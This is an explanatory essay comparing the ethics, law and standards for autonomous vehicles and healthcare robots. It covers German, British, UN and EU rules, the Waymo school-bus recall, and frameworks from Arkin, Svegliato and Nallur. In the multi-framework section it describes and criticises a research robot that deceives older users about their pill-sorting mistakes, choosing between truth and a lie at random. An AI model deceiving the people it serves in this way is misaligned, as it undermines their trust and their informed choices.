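| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |

People preferred the human in every domain. The difference was about twice as large for driving as for successful surgery because the human driver scored much higher than the human surgeon. The machines' scores were almost the same, at 2.80 for driving and 2.71 for surgery. The stories were too different to show that people are more reluctant to let machines make driving decisions than medical ones. The driving story described no particular decision, while the surgery story involved an injured child, parents whom nobody could reach, and a known result.

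Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Giving the medical computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions did not make people significantly more willing to let it decide.

A higher success rate made people more accepting of the computer only when they could compare it directly with a doctor. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer, while 28% still preferred the doctor, who would fail five times as often. But when separate groups each rated one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference. Answers about how good a machine must be can therefore depend heavily on whether the question includes a human alternative.

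People were more comfortable with a machine that only gave advice. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide. Machine advice about moral questions may be less welcome when it replaces a human adviser. In *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, Shryock reports on University of Kent research in which people preferred human moral advisers even when an AI gave the same advice.

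All of this concerns who should decide, whereas Nallur's claim is about how each machine should behave. Someone could object to any machine making life-and-death decisions and still have no view on whether a car and a healthcare robot should follow the same principles.

None of the experiments described here tested the same participants on both cars and healthcare robots. Bigman and Gray used different people for each domain, and the other teams studied one kind of machine at a time. Participants in the car experiments mostly judged how to divide harm among several people, while those in the nursing experiments judged whether to override one person for her own good. A generalist would expect different answers to such different questions, so the results don't particularly support the stronger reading of Nallur's claim, that the principles themselves differ.

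A direct test would need matched cases. For example, a driver alone on an empty road insists on continuing through thick fog, and a patient refuses a tablet. Both understand and accept a 1% chance of serious injury, and neither endangers anyone else. The same participants would say whether the car may take control and whether the robot may give the tablet by force.

If participants allowed only the car to intervene, a generalist could reply that stopping a car is less invasive than putting a drug into someone's body. The researchers could test this objection by replacing both interventions with the same milder one, such as alerting a relative. If participants still wanted more restraint from the robot than from the car, the difference would be much harder to explain by the facts of the two cases.

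## What law and technical standards require of each machine

In June 2017, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, compared a car that will not start because its driver has skipped a required break with a care robot that forces a patient to take her tablets. It concluded that people must remain free to drive tired and to refuse their tablets.

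The commission applied one idea of autonomy to both machines, which a generalist could welcome. But a tired driver can kill other people, while the patient mostly endangers herself, and the commission accepted that a legislature might be entitled to impose such commands after weighing safety against freedom. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the two machines separately. Road law mainly concerns how safely a vehicle behaves towards everyone near it. Health law mainly concerns whether a device helps the patient enough to justify its risks, and whether she has agreed to the treatment.

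### Germany's ethical rules for cars

The German commission drew its members from philosophy, law, engineering, the car industry, consumer groups and the church. Its 20 rules allow automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Another rule puts human life above animals and property. The commission knew that this ranking could go wrong, for instance if damaging a road tanker caused an oil spill that hurt more people. It kept the rule because engineers could already build it and it offered the greatest reduction in harm in most cases.

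The ninth rule deals with unavoidable accidents and has four parts:

- The software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

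The first part would forbid a car from acting on the Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing the young. It would also forbid the gender weights in the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built.

The second and third parts seem to conflict, because software that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes hurt one person instead of three. The commission's answer relies on nobody knowing in advance who will be hurt. Suppose everyone in a town has a 4 in 100,000 chance of dying in traffic this year, and new software would lower everyone's chance to 3 in 100,000. Every resident then has a reason to want the software, including the one who is later hit by a car running it. The commission compares this to vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

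The argument works only if everyone's risk falls equally. If the software cut passengers' risk from 4 to 1 and raised cyclists' risk from 4 to 5, total deaths could still fall, but passengers would be made safer by putting cyclists in more danger.

Once particular people are in danger, the commission does not allow a car to sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree about cases where several people are already in danger and the car can affect only how many survive, and they asked for further study. They also held that nobody has a duty to die for others, which protects the passenger, and that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice bystanders, which protects the pedestrian. These two principles do not clearly settle how an engineer should program a car for Bonnefon and colleagues' choice between one passenger and ten pedestrians.

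The commission doubted that anyone could program such choices in a way that was ethically beyond question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find afterwards that she was not culpable. A programmer would have to turn that judgement about one driver's circumstances into a general rule in advance.

The commission's rules were only advice, but in August 2017 the German government adopted a plan to implement them, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021 parliament put two of them into the Road Traffic Act. An autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and when it cannot avoid endangering someone's life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

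### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a vehicle to drive itself on British roads if it can do so safely and legally, which the Act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The transport secretary must judge safety with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

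As of late 2026, the statement is still a draft. The government published it in June in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. The standard is higher than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported using it for self-driving cars and 39% opposed it. Some thought it too low for a machine, which fits Shariff and colleagues' finding that people demand more of self-driving cars than of human drivers. Companies objected that nobody had defined a higher standard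 or shown how to measure one. The government agreed with the companies, partly because a higher standard could delay cars that would save lives.

The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early trials are too small to show whether vehicles meet one. If careful drivers seriously injure someone once in every 10 million miles, a trial fleet twice as dangerous would still have about an 82% chance of driving a million miles without seriously injuring anyone.

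The draft standard's ten principles describe how a car should behave. They include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, driving predictably, adapting to the weather and responding to the emergency services. None requires a car to explain its decisions, because the government prefers to deal with explainability elsewhere. A car could therefore meet the draft standard without representing any ethical principle, as what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent.

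The sixth principle comes closest to a rule about risk distribution. Under it, a vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Elsewhere in the consultation paper, the government writes that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. The draft principle is weaker because it appears to permit a proportionate increase, and it doesn't define "disproportionate". A company could argue that a small extra risk to cyclists was acceptable if everyone else became much safer.

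The Act also makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and gives the person in the driving seat immunity from most driving offences while the system is in control. Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving vehicle and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

### The United Nations rules

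On 24 June 2026 a United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the common requirements as a way to avoid rules that differ from country to country. The British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

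The forum works through two treaties, so there are two texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

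GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists four duties that the proposal for the second text places on the manufacturer: run a safety management system; test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads; present a safety case; and monitor the vehicles after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The draft of Regulation 185 set almost the same benchmark as Britain's, the safety of a competent and careful human driver.

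These are safety requirements, and the published summaries mention no rule for choosing between victims.

### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children.

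The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. The agency's summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes how a car with no safety operator came out of a side street on 22 September and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

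Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were programmed to remain stopped for a school bus, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software in some cars then determined that they were in the bus's way, and they drove on to avoid holding it up.

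The car was following a reasonable rule when another rule should have come first. Ross's prima facie duties can conflict in the same way, and the Stanford group's planner handles such conflicts by giving each constraint its own penalty. Waymo corrected the order of priority so that moving out of a vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

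By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused, and that the company had received its 20th citation of the school year after the update, by 1 December.

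An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The Andersons' eldercare robot would refer some hard cases to a human overseer, and this incident shows that such a safeguard depends on the overseer being right.

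Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, Waymo's chief safety officer makes a similar comparison in the company's defence, claiming that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in the district. Even if this is true, the law requires every driver to stop for the bus, and a good overall record doesn't excuse a driver who fails to.

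The dispute involves two ways of judging a fleet: by how much harm it causes overall compared with human drivers, and by how it behaves in a particular situation. Britain's draft principles rely mainly on the second, so a car that passed school buses would have trouble meeting them even if it had never hit anyone.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March.

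### Medical devices and the patient's benefit

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers a healthcare robot if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease, or compensating for a disability. The manufacturer must show that any risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening that balance. It must remove hazards through design where it can, then add protection such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training only for the risks that remain.

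Suppose a robotic exoskeleton helps half of a group of stroke patients walk again, and one patient in 200 falls while using it. A manufacturer might reasonably call that risk acceptable. If ordinary physiotherapy helped just as many patients without any falls, the risk would be much harder to defend, because the robot would add little benefit. By contrast, the British and UN benchmarks for cars don't depend on what the passenger gains from the journey, so a car has to be as safe on a trip to the shops as on a trip to hospital.

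The manufacturer also needs clinical evidence, which can come from its own studies of patients or, under certain conditions, from data on an equivalent device. It must keep this evidence up to date after the device goes on sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body normally checks the manufacturer's work before sale. The Andersons' test with five ethicists would not meet the requirement for clinical evidence, because it measured agreement with the robot's choices, not their effect on patients.

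### Consent to treatment

Medical device law governs whether a manufacturer may sell a robot, but a patient can still refuse treatment from a robot that complies with it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires free and informed consent in medicine, and national laws set out the details.

In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions. She lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate her choice. An unwise choice is not enough to show that she lacks capacity. If she lacks it, those caring for her must act in her best interests. They may restrain her only if they reasonably believe this is necessary to prevent harm to her and the restraint is proportionate.

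An English court applied an earlier version of this test in 1993 to a patient known as C, who had paranoid schizophrenia and a gangrenous foot. His surgeon thought he would probably die without an amputation, but C refused one. The court decided that he was able to make this decision despite his illness, and forbade the hospital to amputate without his consent. MedEthEx gives similar advice in the antibiotic case.

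English law and MedEthEx differ over patients whose autonomy is only partly impaired. MedEthEx may advise a health worker to challenge such a patient's refusal again. English law allows the worker to keep talking to her, but if she has capacity, nobody may treat her against her will, however much depression or fear affects her choice. A low autonomy score would therefore not be enough to let a robot give care by force. Somebody would have to establish that the patient lacks capacity, using a test that Parliament wrote with human carers in mind.

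Road users have no comparable right. A cyclist can't refuse to share the road with driverless cars, and the authorities that approve the cars don't ask her individually. A passenger, however, can decline to get in, and the German commission considered it ethically questionable to make anyone use a fully automated vehicle.

### Care robots outside medical device law

Whether a care robot counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do, as shown by the label, instructions and advertising. The Medical Device Regulation excludes software for general purposes, even when it is used in a hospital, and software for lifestyle and well-being. A robot sold to keep an older person company, fetch her glasses and remind her of appointments normally falls outside the regulation. The regulation probably applies if the manufacturer claims that the robot detects depression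 or adjusts the dose of a medicine.

Manufacturers of nearly identical robots can therefore have very different legal duties. The manufacturer of the companion robot must still obey general product safety law, and often machinery law, but it needs no clinical evidence that the robot benefits its user. This gap matters for machine ethics because daily care involves many of the choices that the Andersons studied, including when to remind someone and when to leave her alone.

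The technical standard ISO 13482, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2014, covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, robots that physically assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices. The standard requires designers to identify hazards such as collisions, crushing, unstable movement and battery faults, estimate the risks and reduce them. It also covers wrong decisions by the robot, but treats them as a source of physical danger. It provides no method for weighing privacy against safety.

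BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016, applies the same procedure to ethics. It defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, social or environmental well-being. The hazards it covers include deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on a robot. For example, a designer might notice that a companion robot's affectionate voice could lead a lonely user to think it loves her. The designer would then judge how likely and how serious this is, and change the voice or have the robot remind her that it is a machine.

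The guide covers robots in general, including cars, which shows that ethical guidance can apply to more than one domain. A designer still has to know the domain to decide which hazards matter. The guide is advisory, so a manufacturer does not break the law just by ignoring it.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI it classes as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy and security. High-risk AI includes AI in many medical devices that a notified body must assess, as well as certain uses on a separate list, such as recognising people's emotions. A companion robot that recognises emotions could therefore be high-risk even if it isn't a medical device.

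The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover.

The EU AI Act treats road vehicles differently. Its high-risk duties do not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval. Instead, EU lawmakers must take those duties into account when they write vehicle rules, so even under a law meant to cover AI in general, the requirements for cars come from rules specific to vehicles.

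Since February 2025, nobody has been allowed to sell or use an AI system that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This ban is particularly relevant to care, where a companion robot that used an old woman's confusion to persuade her to hand over her savings would probably break it, whether or not the robot was a medical device.

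### Who answers for a healthcare robot

Care robots have no well-known counterpart to the Waymo case, in which a regulator investigated how a machine ranked its duties. The closest court cases concern surgical robots, which a surgeon controls. In 2008 Fred Taylor, a patient in Washington State, suffered serious complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. Taylor later died, and his widow sued the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical. A jury found for the company, but in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the company had a duty to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought the robot.

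Responsibility in that case was split among a manufacturer, a hospital and a surgeon, and it would be harder to divide if a robot chose its own actions. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software in a car or healthcare robot can claim compensation from the manufacturer. A hospital or care home can also be liable for carelessly using a robot that has no defect.

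Few of these texts state ethical rules. The German commission's rules and BS 8611 do, but both are advisory. The binding ethical rules are the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, the law of consent, and the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people. The UN regulations, the Medical Device Regulation and ISO 13482 state safety requirements, although the medical regulation has to specify whose benefit can justify a risk. Britain's draft is also mostly about safety, with a limited rule on fairness between groups.

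| | Autonomous vehicle | Healthcare robot that is a medical device | Care robot outside medical device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is protected** | Occupants and all other road users | Mainly the patient, but also staff and others nearby | The user and others nearby |
| **Benchmark of acceptable conduct** | A careful and competent human driver (Britain and the draft UN regulation); less harm than human drivers (German commission) | Risks acceptable when weighed against benefits to the patient, supported by clinical evidence | General product or machinery safety; ISO 13482 and BS 8611 as guidance |
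| **Who must agree beforehand** | A public authority, where the law requires approval; other road users have no individual say | A notified body for most devices, and the patient or someone acting lawfully for her | Often no outside body; the user must still consent to physical care |
| **Who answers for harm** | The manufacturer or operator; in Britain the insurer pays first | The manufacturer for defects; the hospital or clinician for careless use | The manufacturer for defects; the care provider for careless use |

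## General frameworks fitted to particular domains

Lawmakers have written separate rules for cars and healthcare robots, but engineers would save a lot of work if they could adapt one ethical system to both. Researchers have tried this by changing the system at different levels. Ronald Arkin reused the software architecture of a military system with different rules, and a group at the University of Massachusetts kept a planning method but changed the moral test its plans must pass. Nallur proposes going further, with one machine that shifts its confidence between whole moral theories as its surroundings change.

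### A governor for armed aircraft

Arkin's ethical governor began as a check on an unmanned aircraft carrying missiles and bombs. It permits or blocks each attack proposed by the aircraft's ordinary control software. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into statements that are true or false, such as whether the target is near a cultural landmark. It then tests the attack against a list of constraints. These include prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, such as a ban on attacking hospitals, and obligations from the rules for a particular mission, which may require the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The aircraft may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. Even then, the governor blocks the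 attack unless it can find a weapon and a release point that keep the damage to civilians and buildings below a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.

In one simulated mission the aircraft spotted enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another it approved a strike on a convoy from a position that spared a hospital and a block of flats, although the blast might have killed the people in a nearby taxi. The weapon data and damage limits in these tests were hypothetical. Nallur doubts that any known governor could weigh the harm of an attack against its military purpose, as the principle of proportionality requires.

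Arkin wanted to use the design outside war too. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) wrote that robots in eldercare and childcare also need something to hold them to moral standards. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said the whole point of the architecture was to be general, and gave a governor for healthcare as his example.

### Six rules for a conversation

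That healthcare governor is part of a robot that sits with a Parkinson's patient and her carer. The disease can weaken a patient's control of her facial muscles until her face looks blank whatever she feels. Carers may then misread her, and the relationship suffers. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2017) designed the robot to protect both people's dignity by stepping in when a conversation goes wrong.

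The robot's evidence set contains twelve true-or-false statements, which it works out from microphones, cameras, a pressure sensor in the patient's seat and her medical history. Six rules use two statements each:

| Rule | Type | When the robot steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays well above her own average for longer than a set time |
| Foul language | Prohibition | She uses offensive words more often than a set limit |
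| Interrupting | Prohibition | She talks over the carer with more than an "uh-huh" or "I see" |
| Withdrawal | Prohibition | She stays quiet for longer than a set time |
| Staying | Obligation | She is out of her seat for longer than a set time |
| Safety | Obligation | The patient or the carer may be at risk |

To apply the yelling rule, the robot first measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes of the session. Suppose, with invented figures, that she averages 60 decibels and the rule allows her 10 more for up to three seconds. If she speaks at 72 decibels for four seconds, she exceeds both limits, which triggers the rule. The robot turns its head towards her and says something like "Let's calm down now." In other situations, it might tell a withdrawn patient a joke or ask a patient who has left her seat to come back. If somebody is at risk, it asks both people to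 stop what they are doing.

When several rules apply at once, safety takes priority, and the robot picks at random between rules of equal rank. It speaks only one line at a time but can add gestures for lower-ranking rules if they don't need body parts already in use. It also keeps a short record of what it has tried so that it doesn't repeat failed interventions.

### What the mediator kept from the weapon

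Shim and Arkin kept the separation between gathering evidence and applying rules. They also kept most of the governor's format for storing a rule: its type, its source, whether it is active, a description in words and a logical condition. They added one field, for the response that a broken rule triggers. The military governor did not need this field because it only decided whether to permit an attack, whereas a mediator needs several things it can say and do.

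They had to replace all the ethical content. For the rules about anger, they drew on guides for health workers, including a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse. An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease then reviewed the rules and asked that safety come before everything else and that the patient's diagnosis count for more. The expert also warned that some of the robot's lines seemed to blame the patient. Guidance for one group of patients therefore needed rewriting for another, which suggests that "healthcare" may be too broad a domain for one set of rules.

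The governor's purpose also changed, from checking the aircraft's planned actions to evaluating the people in the room with the mediator. No component checks whether the robot's own remarks are kind or fair before it speaks. An engineer who reuses this architecture therefore gets a convenient way to store and apply rules, but not the original protection against unethical actions by the machine.

Five of the six rules apply only to the patient. A carer who shouted, swore or interrupted would trigger a rule only if somebody was at risk, even though the project began with the worry that carers stigmatise patients. The withdrawal rule is also risky because Parkinson's disease often softens a patient's voice, which the robot could mistake for reluctance to talk. And a patient who gets up before the end may simply have decided to stop. MedEthEx would have scored her autonomy, but the mediator has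 no rule for it.

Another component focuses more on the carer. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin planned a robot that would monitor whether the patient's and carer's emotional states match. In *Intervening Ethical Governor* (Shim, Arkin and Pettinati, 2017), this component looks for moments when the patient feels shame and the carer shows too little empathy, and responds only with gestures. The governor takes over in more extreme situations. In *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Pettinati and Arkin later developed a model that identifies what has gone wrong in the relationship before the robot chooses how to help.

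For the user study, Shim, Arkin and Pettinati put the governor into a humanoid robot and filmed it intervening in several staged scenes. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and asked them in interviews whether the robot had responded appropriately. This is a sensible way to find remarks that older people would consider rude or puzzling, and the team used the interviews to look for improvements. But watching a quarrel on film is very different from having a robot tell you to calm down in front of your husband. The study also could not show whether the robot improves care.

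### A planner with a separate moral test

Shim and Arkin had to change how their governor responds as well as its rules. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, proposed a cleaner separation between a machine's task and its ethics. Their system has three parts:

- a decision-making model, which lists the situations the machine can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards for doing the task well;
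- an ethical context, which contains whatever a moral theory needs to know about the domain;
- a moral principle, which every plan either passes or fails.

A plan here is a policy, meaning a complete set of instructions that names an action for every situation. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, express the machine's choice in one line:

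maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π)

V(π) is the total expected reward of policy π, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies the moral principle. The machine chooses the policy with the highest V(π) among those for which ρ(π) is true.

Svegliato and colleagues offer moral principles based on three theories. Divine command theory holds that acts are wrong because God forbids them, and the software version is a list of situations the machine must never enter. For prima facie duties, the designer sets a penalty for neglecting each duty and a limit on a policy's expected total penalty. For virtue ethics, the machine's conduct must match examples of good conduct.

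A sample program in Svegliato's npm library shows the separation. One line creates an agent on a grid of fifteen squares with its goal in a corner. Another creates the ethics, a divine command that forbids three numbered squares, which are the other three corners if the count starts from zero. A third solves the problem. A programmer could replace the grid with a road and the three squares with three dangerous manoeuvres without changing the method that finds the policy.

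### What the moral test costs

The team tested the approach in driving simulations. A moral test usually makes a car's trip longer, and the following example uses invented figures to show how to measure the delay. A car drives down a street that takes four minutes at normal speed and seven at low speed. The street is crowded with pedestrians on 30% of trips, and the designer sets a penalty of 5 points for passing a crowd at normal speed.

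| Policy | Expected time | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive at normal speed | 4.0 minutes | 1.5 |
| Slow down only for crowds | 4.9 minutes | 0 |
| Always drive slowly | 7.0 minutes | 0 |

Without a moral test, the car always drives at normal speed. If a divine command forbids driving at normal speed through a crowd, the best remaining policy is to slow down only for crowds. The task value lost is the extra time this policy takes, 0.9 minutes per trip, or 22.5% of the original time.

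If the designer instead uses a prima facie duty with a limit of 2 points, driving at normal speed is acceptable because its expected penalty is only 1.5, and the car does not slow for anyone. With a limit of 1 point, normal speed would be unacceptable, and the car would slow for crowds again. The pedestrians' safety therefore depends on the limit, which the planner cannot determine.

A simulation can confirm that a car complies with its moral test and measure how much time the test adds. Svegliato and colleagues also ran a user study with experts in planning and robotics, who were well suited to testing whether developers can use the method but not to judging whether the moral limits are right.

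The same planner could run a care robot. A designer might forbid the robot to be in the bathroom while a resident is undressed, without changing the planning method. But the division between task and ethics suits driving better. A car that follows ethical constraints mostly loses time, and a few minutes' delay seems acceptable for a pedestrian's safety. A care robot's task is to look after somebody, so a robot that stays out of the bathroom might miss a fall that nobody else notices. The formula puts the moral test ahead of any amount of task value, so a designer would have to treat the resident's welfare as a duty in the ethical context, and not merely as the robot's task. The Andersons' robot avoids this problem because it treats every action as an ethical choice, even recharging.

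The formula also gives no answer when every policy fails the test. The Stanford group's planner handles that situation on the road with soft constraints, and a care robot would need something similar.

In their later work, Nashed and colleagues added the idea of a moral community, which in philosophy means everyone whose interests count morally. For a car, this clearly includes strangers on the pavement. A care robot's designer must decide how much the interests of a resident's visitors or of tired night staff should limit what the robot does for the resident. Two designers could use the same planner and duties and still disagree about whom the duties protect.

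### Several theories in one machine

The systems described so far each apply only one moral outlook once the machine is running. Other researchers build machines that contain several moral theories at once. Nallur describes one called HERA, in which each ethical principle is a logical formula and the robot can check an action against any of them. A person must first draw a diagram of what each action would cause, and the robot cannot revise it when circumstances change.

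In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) began a project on how a robot should reconcile conflicting ethical theories. One result is a design for a robot that helps older adults practise sorting their pills. When someone makes a mistake, the robot can tell them the truth or falsely encourage them so that they don't give up.

Chen, Arkin and colleagues, in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, built six sets of cases for a robot choosing whether to tell a person the truth or deceive her. One set came from 100 responses from the public. The other five came from 22 ethics experts and covered utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. Somebody chooses a set in advance. The robot then detects whether the person is performing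 acceptably or poorly and whether she is calm or frustrated, finds the matching case, and picks truth or deception at random, using probabilities from the survey.

The random choice is hard to defend. If deception has a probability of 40% in a given case, the robot will lie to the person in about four out of ten identical situations. Respondents disagreed about lying, but that does not mean they wanted a robot that lies some of the time. The robot also uses only two features, each with two values, so it can distinguish just four situations. It would treat a harmless slip and a dangerous double dose of a heart medicine alike if the person's overall performance and mood were the same.

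### Nallur's remedy

Nallur thinks a single machine should adapt to different contexts by updating its credence in each moral theory (its degree of belief that the theory is correct), while staying consistent within each context. He borrows the idea from the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that people who are unsure which theory is right should choose the action with the best expected value across the theories they find plausible.

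The calculation can be done by hand. Suppose a resident has had a fall and the robot has promised not to tell her daughter. A consequentialist theory scores telling the daughter at +5 because she could prevent another fall. A duty-based theory scores it at −8 because it breaks a promise. Staying silent scores 0 under both theories.

| Credence in consequentialism | Expected value of telling | Decision |
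|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 8 = +1.1 | Tell |
| 50% | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.5 | Stay silent |

The robot's decision changes when its credence in consequentialism passes about 62%. A designer could set this credence to 70% in a hospital and 50% in a private home, and the same robot would behave differently in each.

These sums assume that 5 points on one theory are worth as much as 5 points on the other, but neither theory provides a way to convert between them. MacAskill has proposed a voting method that avoids this problem by using only the order in which each theory ranks the options. With two options, the method selects the one preferred by the theory with more than half the credence. Voting and expected value can give different results. At a credence of 55% in consequentialism, the vote favours telling the daughter, while the expected value is −0.85, which favours silence.

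A deeper difficulty with changing credences by context is that moving from a hospital to a private home gives nobody new evidence that consequentialism is false. A generalist would keep the same credences everywhere and apply the theories to the different facts of each place. Nallur suggests that different theories might be correct in different situations, which would justify changing the credences, but that is the stronger reading of his original claim and he doesn't argue for it. Without such an argument, the percentages are better understood as settings that reflect what people want from machines in each domain. Somebody then has to choose those settings, which requires the concrete account of good conduct that the method was supposed to help provide.

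A machine would also have to identify which context it is in. Nallur mentions emergency vehicles that might choose both the hospital and the route, and asks whether an autonomous system should prioritize a wounded adult with a good chance of recovery over children. Such an ambulance is both a road vehicle and a healthcare machine, so consistency within each context doesn't help when the two contexts call for different priorities.

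### Domain rules under a general principle

The philosopher William Bauer replied to Nallur that machines need general principles as well as domain-specific ones, because some machines will work in more than one domain. For example, a robot that pushes a wheelchair has rules for the care home about respecting the resident's wishes, and rules for the street about traffic. If the resident tells it to cross against a red light, both sets of rules apply and they conflict.

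Bauer's solution is two-level utilitarianism, a theory from the British philosopher R. M. Hare. The lower level consists of everyday rules, which people follow because doing so generally makes the world happier. The upper level is the principle of utility, which says that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Bauer would have a machine start with its rules, which can be specific to a domain. It would calculate utility only when the rules don't settle what to do and it has enough time and information. It would then adopt the answer as a new rule.

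Suppose crossing on red is worth 1 point to the resident but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, which would subtract 5,000 points. The expected loss is 5 points, so the robot waits for the green light. It might then store a rule that traffic signals come before the resident's wishes. At three in the morning, on an empty road, the chance of an accident might be 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss only 0.05 points. Crossing would be the better choice, but the robot follows its stored rule and waits.

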